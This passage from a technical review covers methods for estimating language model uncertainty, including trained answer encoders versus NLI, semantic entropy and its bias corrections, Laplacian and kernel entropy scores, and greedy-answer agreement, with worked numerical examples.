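A typical pair in the first row is "Charles Darwin." and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859." Both answer the question of who wrote the book. In the third row, the changed copy names Alfred Wallace instead of Darwin, and the sentence encoder rates it as nearly identical because everything else is the same.

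The longer Darwin answer contains a date that the shorter one lacks, so entailment holds in only one direction. A perfect NLI model would give such a pair an average of about 0.5. The low NLI score of 0.29 is therefore partly due to the choice of rule, and the looser rule would accept many of these pairs. But 0.29 is well below 0.5, so the model must often have missed the valid direction as well.

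The averages also don't show how well a tool separates equivalent pairs from different ones, because Hoche and colleagues report NLI scores only for equivalent pairs. If conflicting answers score close to zero, a tool that averages 0.29 on equivalent pairs could still be usable with a low threshold. A better test is to put each tool into a complete uncertainty score and measure how well that score predicts errors.

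### An encoder trained on model answers

As a replacement, Hoche and colleagues propose an encoder that takes the question together with one answer and outputs a vector. The similarity of two answers is again the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Unlike an NLI model, the encoder processes each answer only once, and comparing the vectors takes almost no computation.

For training data, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions from Natural Questions. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the gold answer. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer a, another right answer b and a wrong answer w to the same question. Training minimises

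max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, b) + 0.2).

This penalty is zero once the similarity between the two right answers exceeds their similarity to the wrong one by at least 0.2. The method needs gold answers but no labels for which answers share a meaning, because it assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This mostly solves the date problem, because if the judge accepts both "1998" and "1 October 1998", training makes them more similar.

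Training the encoder works better when the wrong answers come from the same question. The mean AUROC of one uncertainty score was 0.679 with the untrained encoder, 0.705 after training with wrong answers from other questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question. The encoder can easily recognise an answer to a different question by its topic, so it learns less about the facts that distinguish competing answers to the same question, such as "Darwin" and "Wallace".

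Most of the improvement came from the training examples, but including the question probably helped too. When Hoche and colleagues trained and tested the encoder on answers alone, mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742, and the average fell for every model and every dataset.

### How much the encoder improved error detection

Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on six models not used in its training, three text models and three that answer questions about images. Each model answered questions from three datasets, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each question, they generated a greedy answer and 20 samples at temperature 1. A language model compared the greedy answer with the gold answer. They then calculated seven existing uncertainty scores, once with the original tool and once with the new encoder.

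The new encoder gave a higher AUROC in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best score with an existing tool had a mean AUROC of 0.68, and the best with the new encoder had 0.76. Three of the six exceptions involved a score based on token probabilities, which uses the encoder only to weight tokens, not to compare answers. Without that score, the new encoder gave a higher AUROC in 105 of 108 comparisons.

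Semantic entropy, which originally used strict bidirectional entailment, improved on average. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and WebQuestions contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Dataset | AUROC with NLI | AUROC with the new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| Three image datasets | 0.641 | 0.691 |
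| All 18 combinations | 0.610 | 0.726 |

The large gains on TriviaQA and WebQuestions partly reflect very poor results for NLI. An AUROC of 0.488 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy with NLI reached 0.672, whereas Lamb and colleagues got 0.755 for a model of the same family and size at the same temperature. The most likely explanation is the prompt, in which Hoche and colleagues deliberately placed no limits on the length or form of the answers so that the phrasing would vary naturally. Such answers are realistic for a chatbot, but NLI does worst on them. The gains would probably be smaller with a prompt that asks for one brief sentence.

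There are other reasons for caution:

- The test models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and the tasks were short factual questions. Long explanations may be different.
- The assumption that all right answers mean the same fails for questions with several correct answers. If asked to name a moon of Jupiter, "Io" and "Europa" are both right, and the training would push the encoder to treat them as equivalent.
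- The training never compares two wrong answers, although "Sydney" and "Melbourne" should stay apart and two versions of "Sydney" should match. Hoche and colleagues show one reassuring example, in which two phrasings of "Madrid is the capital of France" have a similarity of 0.98, but one example is little evidence.
- Sorting answers into groups requires a similarity threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of one entropy score from 0.656 to 0.751, a change almost as large as the gain from replacing NLI. The main results use 0.5, which they fixed in advance, so tuning could improve them further.

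Better ranking also didn't always mean better calibration. For one of the scores that use graded similarities, calibration got slightly worse on four of the six datasets. Hoche and colleagues say they will release the trained encoder when a venue accepts the paper. Until then, anyone using the method has to repeat the training, which takes fairly little work because the dataset is small and six different starting encoders gave nearly the same results.

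### Whether the choice of tool matters

These results are compatible with an earlier finding by Farquhar and colleagues, noted by Hoche and colleagues, that switching between existing comparison tools brought only limited improvements. Farquhar and colleagues compared existing tools with each other, on answers that their prompt kept to a single brief sentence, whereas Hoche and colleagues compared existing tools with a purpose-built one, on answers of any length. If all the existing tools share the same weaknesses, switching between them will not help much.

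Existing tools can differ a lot when the form of the answers changes. Chen and Mueller swapped the similarity measure in their confidence score for GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured the resulting AUROC. Word overlap is the number of words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Dataset | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | 1 − contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.794 |
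| Commonsense multiple choice | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.727 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.892 |
| SVAMP mathematics | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.901 |

NLI was much better on trivia, where answers vary in wording, and much worse on multiple choice, where simple overlap is enough. It made little difference on the mathematics problems. Exact or nearly exact matching is therefore the sensible choice for numbers and fixed options. For short sentences, DeBERTa and a prompted model are both reasonable. For unconstrained answers, the evidence now favours a comparison tool trained on such answers, although it comes mainly from one paper.

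### Grouping by embeddings alone

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, also do without the NLI model, but they use an existing sentence encoder without further training. They encode each answer together with the question and group the vectors by distance. An algorithm tries different numbers of groups, rejects any grouping that contains a loosely packed group, and looks for one whose groups are compact and far apart. Each group has an actual answer at its centre, which a person can read to see what the group stands for.

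This method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of four models, each with about seven billion parameters, and five datasets. Many of the margins were small. With Falcon-7B on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.796, against 0.791 for semantic entropy with NLI, and both figures had a standard deviation of 0.02.

The comparison also favours the new method because Raveendran and colleagues tuned two thresholds separately for every model and dataset to maximise AUROC. This tuning requires questions with known answers, and the thresholds may not carry over to new questions. The results show that NLI is not essential for short answers, but not that embeddings are better.

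The prompt probably explains much of why this works, even though a sentence encoder gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so the key fact makes up most of the text and there is little shared wording to hide a difference. Their encoder had also been trained on NLI data, with contradictory sentences as examples to keep apart.

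The grouping procedure puts the samples into at least two groups unless all their vectors are practically identical. Ten samples that all mean Canberra but are phrased differently would therefore always show some disagreement. This happens less often with short answers, but the procedure would need changing to handle full sentences.

### Keeping the logical relations

Dong and colleagues use more of the NLI model's output than strict grouping does, which records only whether two answers are equivalent. They also record one-way entailments and contradictions, and represent the answers as a graph with an arrow from each specific answer to the more general ones it entails. The probability of a general answer then counts as support for the specific answers that entail it.

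If one sample gives the launch date as "1998" and two give "1 October 1998", strict grouping gives two meanings and an entropy of 0.64. The graph has an arrow from the full date to the year, so all three samples count toward the full date and the entropy is zero. When several specific answers remain, contradictions between them increase the final score.

With Falcon-7B-Instruct, this raised AUROC over semantic entropy on all four datasets, from 0.824 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.752 on Natural Questions. The error margins are about 0.04 to 0.05, so the gain on TriviaQA could be due to chance. Across eight models, four datasets and three measures of quality, the method had the best result in roughly half of the 96 cases. The gains tended to be larger where one-way entailments were more common (a correlation of 0.57), which is consistent with the extra relations causing the gains.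 The method uses the same NLI classifications as strict grouping, so it can compensate for an overly strict grouping rule but not for entailments the classifier misses.

### The number of comparisons

The cost depends on which answers the score compares. For NLI, each pair takes two runs, one in each direction.

| Approach | Model runs for M samples | Runs for ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| NLI, greedy answer against each sample | 2M | 20 |
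| NLI, each sample against one member of each existing group | 2(M − 1) to M(M − 1) | 18 to 90 |
| NLI, every pair of samples, as for graded similarities and logical graphs | M(M − 1) | 90 |
| Encoder, samples only | M | 10 |
| Encoder, greedy answer and samples | M + 1 | 11 |

A prompted language model needs as many calls as an NLI model needs runs. Comparing each sample with only one member of each group takes far fewer comparisons when the samples have few distinct meanings. In the Australian example, it takes 12 pairs instead of 45 if the samples are taken in the order of the original table. Identical strings need no comparison, which reduces the number to five pairs, or ten runs.

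Using 20 samples, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for the NLI comparisons and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder. The difference matters when scoring millions of answers or comparing large sets of samples with one another. Checking a greedy answer against ten samples with NLI already takes little time compared with generating the samples, so accuracy is a better reason than speed to replace NLI.

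## Scoring the whole set of samples: semantic entropy and its variants

Semantic entropy groups the samples into clusters by meaning, then computes the entropy of the cluster probabilities. Counting the samples in each cluster usually estimates those probabilities well enough, so most of the avoidable error comes from the clustering. The main alternatives skip clustering and use the similarity between every pair of answers. All these scores apply to the question as a whole, so they don't use the greedy answer.

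### The clustering algorithm

The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues goes through the samples once and compares each new one with a single member of each existing cluster.

1. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample. If none is left, stop.
3. Compare it with the first member of the oldest cluster, running the NLI model in both directions with the question included.
4. If each answer entails the other, add the sample to that cluster and return to step 2.
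5. If not, make the same comparison with the first member of the next cluster, and so on.
6. If no cluster matches, start a new one with this sample and return to step 2.

In the Australian example, the first "Canberra." starts a cluster and the other five Canberra answers join it. "Sydney." does not match "Canberra." and starts a second cluster, which the other two Sydney answers join. "Melbourne." matches neither and starts a third. The cluster sizes are six, three and one.

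One comparison per cluster is enough only if the verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. NLI verdicts sometimes break this rule. Suppose the classifier matches "It's Canberra." with both other phrasings but doesn't match "Canberra." with "The capital is Canberra." If "It's Canberra." comes first among the Canberra answers, all six form one cluster. If either of the other phrasings comes first, "It's Canberra." joins its cluster but the third phrasing doesn't, so the Canberra answers split into groups of four and two. With the samples in random order, this split happens two times out of three.

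Comparing every pair removes the dependence on order but still requires a rule for what counts as a cluster. Joining any answers linked by a chain of matches would keep the six together here, but in other cases a single false match would merge two different answers. Requiring every answer in a cluster to match every other avoids such mergers but causes more splits. A check that needs less computation is to shuffle the samples a few times and see whether the clusters change.

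False splits seem to be fairly common. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared clusterings with human labels for 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each of 131 questions with several correct answers. On questions where a person labeled all the responses as having the same meaning, an NLI model put 11% of pairs in different clusters, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge entailment, separated 20%.

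### Cluster probabilities from tokens or from counts

Semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. There are two ways to estimate p(c).

The first method adds up the model's probabilities for the strings in the cluster, so it requires token probabilities, which open models and some commercial ones provide. The second uses the share of samples in the cluster and requires only the text. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

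In the Australian example, both give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the sample shares equal the model's probabilities. The entropy over the five strings is 1.56 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). Over the three meanings it is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If the NLI model splits off "The capital is Canberra.", the clusters have four, two, three and one members, and the entropy rises to 1.28. This removes more than half of the benefit of clustering, even though the sampled answers have not changed.

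The token version has two complications, the first of which is repeated strings. The sum for a cluster should include each distinct string once, because a string's probability already reflects how often the model produces it. Adding up the probabilities of all ten samples would instead give Canberra 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, Sydney 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and Melbourne 0.1. Rescaling these totals to sum to 1 gives Sydney 41% instead of 30%, and the entropy is 0.84.

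An answer's probability also depends on its length, because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1. Long answers therefore tend to have low probabilities whatever they mean. Length normalisation replaces the probability of an N-token answer with its Nth root, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues use it but say it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made a large difference on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short.

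After length normalisation, the numbers are no longer probabilities. Suppose that every word, full stop and end marker in the example is one token. "Canberra." then has three tokens and a normalised value of 0.2^(1/3) = 0.58, "It's Canberra." has four and a value of 0.67, and "The capital is Canberra." has six and a value of 0.76. These add up to 2.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing each cluster's sum by the total over all clusters gives Canberra 64%, Sydney 21% and Melbourne 15%. The entropy happens to be 0.90 again, but the distribution is different.

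As the number of samples grows, the share of samples with each meaning converges to how often the model gives that meaning. This makes the count version easier to interpret than the token version with length normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues say that the count version converges to the token version, but the example shows that this is not generally true with length normalisation.

In practice, it makes little difference whether cluster probabilities come from token probabilities or from counts. McCabe and colleagues compared the two across five small open models and four datasets. On average, they would have had to move at most 5.3% of the probability to turn one distribution into the other, and usually much less. Token probabilities did help in one case, when a very rare answer turned up in a small sample, because counts give such an answer at least 1/M while its token probability can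 be far lower. I would use counts unless token probabilities are already available.

### The 2023 estimator

The 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues does not weight the clusters by their probabilities. It averages over the distinct clusters:

SE ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ_i log p(C_i),

where |C| is the number of clusters. The paper calls this an unbiased estimate of semantic entropy, but it is not. In the Australian example, it gives (0.51 + 1.20 + 2.30)/3 = 1.34 instead of 0.90. No distribution over three outcomes can have an entropy above log 3 = 1.10.

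The formula wrongly gives Melbourne, with one sample, the same weight as Canberra, with six. Averaging over the ten samples instead gives (6 × 0.51 + 3 × 1.20 + 1 × 2.30)/10 = 0.90. This average would be unbiased if the cluster probabilities were exact, because sampling already produces each meaning in proportion to its probability.

The error can also change which question looks more uncertain. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has 0.69. The 2023 formula gives 1.20 for the nine-to-one split and 0.69 for the even split, so the question with more agreement scores as more uncertain.

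The later version by Farquhar and colleagues rescales the cluster probabilities to sum to 1 and then uses them as weights, as in the definition. Rescaling matters even without length normalisation, because the sampled strings rarely cover all of the model's probability. If all the samples mean Canberra but their phrasings cover only half of the probability, the 2023 formula gives −log 0.5 = 0.69, while the later one gives zero. Values and thresholds from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and new work should use the later one.

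### Why the entropy from counts is too low

Even with perfect clusters, entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average. Small samples miss rare meanings, and they tend to make the shares of the other meanings more uneven than the true probabilities, which also lowers the entropy.

The ten samples in the Australian example match the model's probabilities exactly, which is unusual. Over many batches from the same model, the average entropy would be 0.78 with ten samples per batch and 0.67 with five, instead of 0.90. This underestimate grows with the number of possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With five or more such meanings, the rarest would appear less than once per ten samples on average.

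Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Their methods use the singletons, the species seen only once, because many singletons suggest that many more species remain unseen. If f₁ is the number of singleton clusters, the Good-Turing estimate of the share of probability that the observed meanings cover is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/M.

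In the Australian example, Melbourne is the only singleton, so Ĉ = 0.9. McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size, by dividing the number of observed clusters by Ĉ. Here that gives 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3. The estimate is rough because 90% of the probability corresponds to 90% of the meanings only if all meanings are equally likely.

The Chao-Shen estimator uses Ĉ to correct the entropy:

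H = −Σ_i Ĉp_i log(Ĉp_i) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp_i)^M],

where p_i is the share of samples in cluster i. Multiplying by Ĉ leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that probability appears at least once in M samples, and dividing by it compensates for similar meanings that did not appear. Melbourne's share falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and its term is divided by 0.61. The total rises from 0.90 to 1.06. This is too high, because the uncorrected value was already right for this unusually representative batch.

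Good-Turing fails when every sample is a singleton, since Ĉ is then zero, and it changes nothing when there are no singletons. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, the Laplacian eigenvalue score explained below. They use the larger estimate, or only the second if all samples are singletons. They then replace Ĉ in the Chao-Shen formula with the number of observed clusters divided by the result.

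They tested the estimators against an entropy computed from 100 samples with token probabilities. The table gives the mean squared error with ten samples for Llama-3.1-8B. POTATO is the set of questions with several correct answers.

| Dataset | Plain counts | Chao-Shen | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
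| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The combined estimator had the lowest error for all 20 pairs of model and dataset, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the typical error falls from about 1.3 nats to 0.9 nats, and 0.9 nats is as much as the whole entropy of the Australian example. The correction can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, a very rare answer appeared among one model's first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was more than ten times too high.

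The test treats the clusters as correct, so it does not measure the effect of false splits, which raise the entropy. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The correction increases the error from some false splits, because it treats a sample that the NLI model wrongly puts in its own cluster as a rare meaning. If one of the six Canberra answers is split off in this way, the plain entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17, and the Chao-Shen estimate from 1.06 to 1.45. It is therefore better to check the clusters on a few dozen questions before correcting for unseen meanings.

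The bias affects error prediction only if it changes how questions rank. It can, because it is larger for questions with more possible meanings. In the same experiments, the corrected entropy ranked questions somewhat better than the uncorrected entropy, but estimating the number of meanings did better than either.

Kuhn and colleagues had already tried the simplest score of this kind, the number of observed clusters. On TriviaQA, the samples formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for their semantic entropy. On CoQA, where most questions produced only one or two clusters, the difference in AUROC was larger (0.66 against 0.77). The count ignores cluster sizes, so ten samples split 8, 1 and 1 get the same score as ten split 4, 3 and 3.

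### Average similarity and Laplacian eigenvalues

Hard clusters are least informative when the answers are long. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD questions and the number of clusters. If each of M samples ends up in its own cluster, the entropy computed from counts is log M, or 2.30 for ten samples, whether the samples are nearly identical or unrelated.

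Lin and colleagues avoid this by working directly with the similarities. They put them in a table W with one row and one column per sample, where the entry w_ij is the similarity of samples i and j, averaged over the two directions. The sum of row i is the degree of sample i, written D_i, and measures how much support the sample gets from the whole set, itself included. The uncertainty score is

U_deg = 1 − (Σ_i D_i)/M²,

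which is the average distance between two samples, if distance means one minus similarity.

If similarities in the Australian example are either 0 or 1, each Canberra answer has degree 6, each Sydney answer has degree 3, and the Melbourne answer has degree 1. The degrees sum to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so the score is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54, which is the chance that two samples picked at random, with replacement, have different meanings.

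The score is also biased at small M because it includes the comparison of each sample with itself. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) removes the effect of those comparisons and makes the score unbiased if the 0/1 similarities are perfect. Leaving the factor out doesn't change the ranking of questions with the same M, since it is the same for all of them.

Lin and colleagues also propose a graded version of the cluster count. They treat the samples as points in a network whose links are the similarities, and compute a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

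L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. If the network falls into separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. When the groups are linked weakly, all but one of these eigenvalues become slightly larger than zero. The score adds up how far each eigenvalue λ_k is below 1:

U_eig = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k).

For perfect 0/1 similarities, the score equals the number of clusters, so it is 3 in the Australian example. With graded similarities, it can lie between whole numbers. In one example by Lin and colleagues, the question asks for the rock group of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters, and the score is slightly above 2. The answers vary more when the question is what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, and the score is almost 6.

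Neither score depends on the order of the samples. The next table shows both scores for the Australian example under three sets of verdicts on the Canberra answers. The middle row uses the intransitive verdicts from the start of this section.

| Verdicts on the Canberra answers | Semantic entropy | Clusters | U_deg | U_eig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three phrasings match | 0.90 | 3 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
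| "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra." match only "It's Canberra." | 0.90 or 1.28 | 3 or 4 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| "The capital is Canberra." matches neither of the others | 1.28 | 4 | 0.70 | 4.0 |

When the verdicts are intransitive, semantic entropy takes one of two values depending on the order in which the samples are clustered, while the other two scores fall halfway between those values. These two scores don't correct the mistaken verdict, but one missing match has a limited effect on them.

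A third score by Lin and colleagues, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L to place each answer in space and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. They found that the choice among the three scores mattered less than the choice of similarity. Entailment worked better than one minus contradiction, and one of their examples suggests why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These do not contradict one another, so a score based on contradiction indicated that the model was fairly certain.

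### Kernel language entropy

The degree score averages the similarities, and the eigenvalue score ignores how large the groups are. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) still compute an entropy, but make it depend on how close the meanings are. They object that semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "Granny Smith" than to "house".

Their method has four steps.

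1. Give each pair of samples a link weight. Each direction adds 1 if the NLI model chooses entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight lies between 0 and 2.
2. Compute the Laplacian of this network, this time without normalising it: L = D − W.
3. Compute the heat kernel K = e^(−tL). This is a new table of similarities in which two answers are also similar if they have links to the same other answers. The setting t controls how far similarity spreads through the network. Rescale K so that every diagonal entry is 1/M.
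4. Take the eigenvalues λ_k of the rescaled table, which sum to 1, and compute −Σ λ_k log λ_k. This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states.

Semantic entropy is the special case in which the matrix entry is 1/M for two samples in the same cluster and zero otherwise. Each cluster then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the samples. In the Australian example, the eigenvalues would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy would be 0.90.

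The heat kernel gives higher values. With t = 0.3, a default that McCabe and colleagues take from the original paper, the example has a kernel entropy of 1.45, even if all NLI verdicts are right. Ten samples with the same meaning score 0.15 instead of zero, because the kernel does not fully merge them at this setting. If t is very large, the score falls to zero for any connected network, however weak the links. Nikitin and colleagues recommend plotting the entropy for artificial networks with more and more links, and choosing a t at which it doesn't collapse too early. In their experiments, this worked about as well as tuning on questions with known answers.

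### Pairwise-similarity entropy

Nguyen and colleagues need no eigenvalues. Their score, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, is

SNNE = −(1/M) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f_ij/τ),

where f_ij is the similarity of samples i and j, and τ is a scale factor unrelated to the sampling temperature. The inner sum is large for a sample that resembles many others. The similarity can come from an NLI model, from embeddings or from word overlap. Semantic entropy from counts is again a special case. If exp(f_ij/τ) is 1/M within a cluster and zero otherwise, the inner sum is the cluster's share of the samples.

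The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is meant to approximate a maximum, so that each answer's score depends mostly on its nearest neighbours and a few odd answers have less influence than in a plain average. This works only for small τ. With τ = 1, which McCabe and colleagues say the original paper found best, an identical answer adds 2.7 to the inner sum and a completely different one still adds 1, so the score behaves much like an average similarity.

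The next table compares the scores on ten samples that are either all the same or split five to five. It uses the NLI results from the earlier comparison of decision rules, with graded entailment for U_deg and SNNE. SNNE is negative here, and values closer to zero mean more uncertainty.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | U_deg | Kernel entropy | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "Canberra." | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −3.30 |
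| "1998" and "1 October 1998" | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −3.08 |
| "Canberra." and "I'm not sure." | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.61 | −2.93 |
| "Canberra." and "Sydney." | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.37 | −2.93 |

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the three splits. The other scores all rate the two compatible dates as less uncertain than the two capitals. Only kernel entropy separates the refusals clearly from the contradiction, because it gives neutral pairs half credit. Whether this separation is desirable depends on the use, since a model that declines to answer half the time isn't certain, even though it isn't contradicting itself.

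All of these scores take little compute once the similarities have been calculated. Kernel entropy needs on the order of a thousand simple operations for ten samples, which Nikitin and colleagues rightly call negligible next to running the language model. Nguyen and colleagues call it impractical at large scale because the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples. With few samples, it is practical to use several scores together. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and kernel entropy from one table of entailment probabilities and combines them into a single confidence score.

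### When different wording looks like disagreement

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that with graded similarities, the average distance between answers can be above zero even when they all mean the same, because different wording can bring their similarity below 1. Correct clusters avoid this problem. The paper studies models that answer questions about images, but the argument applies to any text answers.

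Suppose ten samples all say Canberra in different words, and each pair has a similarity of 0.8. U_deg is then 0.18. It is also 0.18 for nine identical answers of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney", if the two different answers have a similarity of zero. Semantic entropy with correct clusters is zero in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

The effect can be much larger. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, graded entailment between the shortest and longest correct answers to a question averaged only 0.29. If every pair among ten correct answers scored that low, U_deg would be 0.64, higher than the 0.54 for the Australian example, where the answers named three different cities. Clustering might not help, because an NLI model that gives such low scores would probably put the correct answers in separate clusters.

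Huy and colleagues propose to group the answers first, choose one representative per group, and average the distances between representatives, weighted by group size. Differences in wording within a group then don't affect the score, while closely related groups still add less uncertainty than distant ones. Wrongly splitting a group also distorts the score less than in semantic entropy, provided that the two representatives are close. Nikitin and colleagues tested a similar compromise, with the kernel computed over clusters instead of single answers. It beat semantic entropy, but the kernel over single answers did even better, so wording differences were apparently not the main problem in their data.

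Variation in wording inflates uncertainty scores, which does the most harm when the inflation differs between questions. If all answers have about the same form, every score rises by a similar amount and the ranking of questions stays mostly intact. But when some questions produce single words and others full sentences, those answered in sentences will look more uncertain whether or not the model is less sure of them.

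## Scoring the greedy answer against the samples

Greedy agreement, the average similarity between the greedy answer and the samples, is the simplest score for the answer the user sees. In published tests, it predicts errors about as well as scores for the whole set of samples. Its main advantage over them is on questions where the samples mostly agree with each other but not with the greedy answer. The system could show a different answer in such cases, but this has little effect on accuracy for short factual questions and can seriously reduce it for reasoning problems.

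### Greedy agreement

If g is the greedy answer and y₁ to y_M are the samples, greedy agreement is

A(g) = (1/M) Σ_i s(g, y_i),

where s is a similarity between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no NLI verdicts, this is the share of samples that mean the same as g. One minus this share is the disagreement rate. The table gives the numbers for the Australian example, with "Sydney." as the actual greedy answer and the other two for comparison.

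| Displayed answer | Agreement with the samples | Disagreement rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| "Canberra." | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| "Melbourne." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The degree score U_deg is the average of these disagreement rates over the samples. Six samples have a rate of 0.4, three have 0.7 and one has 0.9, so the average is (6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9)/10 = 0.54. U_deg is therefore the right uncertainty score for a user who sees a randomly chosen sample, but it is too low for a user who sees "Sydney."

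Greedy agreement needs far fewer comparisons than U_deg, and wrong NLI verdicts affect it less. For example, the missed match between two Canberra phrasings raised the semantic entropy from 0.90 to 1.28, but it would leave the score for "Sydney." at 0.3, because that score doesn't depend on how the other answers compare with each other.

Greedy agreement is also unbiased. The greedy answer doesn't depend on which samples the model draws, so if the verdicts are correct, the average score over many batches equals the true agreement rate, even for small M. By contrast, entropy estimated from counts is too low on average.

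The score from a single batch can still be far off. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) points out that with short answers, random sampling produces many duplicates and the scores vary considerably between runs. It proposes generating the comparison answers with beam search instead. In the Australian example, five beams would find all five strings, and weighting them by their probabilities would give exactly 0.3 for "Sydney." The method requires token probabilities and works less well when the model can phrase an answer in hundreds of ways.

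When one answer is more detailed than the other, the direction of entailment matters. A sample that says "1 October 1998" fully supports a greedy answer of "1998", but if the two were swapped, the sample would support only part of the greedy answer. One could therefore count a sample as agreeing if it entails the greedy answer, even if the greedy answer doesn't entail the sample. This would halve the number of NLI runs, but it favours vague answers, which are easier to entail.

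### Disagreement as expected loss

Decision theory gives the disagreement rate a more precise meaning. Suppose that showing answer y when the right answer is y′ costs 1 − s(y, y′), so a fully correct answer costs nothing and an unrelated one costs 1. The system doesn't know the right answer, but it can use the model's distribution as a guess. The expected cost, called the risk, is then

R(y) = E[1 − s(y, y′)],

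where y′ is a random answer from the model. Vashurin and colleagues note that the average disagreement with the samples estimates exactly this quantity.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the answer with the lowest risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to statistical machine translation. Its rationale is that a model's distribution can be good overall even when individual outputs are poor. The candidates are usually the samples themselves, and the system compares each with all the others. In the Australian example, the method would return "Canberra.", with a risk of 0.4.

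The result depends on the similarity measure. If only identical strings count as similar, the risk of an answer is one minus its string probability. This risk is 0.7 for "Sydney." and 0.8 for each Canberra phrasing, so the method would pick "Sydney." Judging similarity by meaning makes it pick Canberra instead.

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) consider the case where each answer belongs to one class and any mismatch has a loss of 1. The best answer is then the most frequent one, and its risk is one minus its share of the samples. They also prove that this minimum risk is a lower bound on the model's average loss against the right answer. In the example, the bound holds because at most one of the three cities can be right and the most frequent one has 60% of the samples, so at least 40% of the samples must be wrong.

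The bound works in only one direction, so a low minimum risk does not mean the answer is right. If all ten samples wrongly say Sydney, the minimum risk is zero. The decision-theoretic reading is weak here because the disagreement rate equals the expected loss only if the model's distribution approximates the truth well. Daheim and colleagues address one source of error by combining the outputs of several models with different weights. Their results improved more when the models' predictions were more diverse.

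In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) turn the assumption that consistency can stand in for confidence into testable statements. They found that the assumption commonly held across eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and database queries. This supports using agreement to rank answers, but it doesn't show that an agreement rate of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being right.

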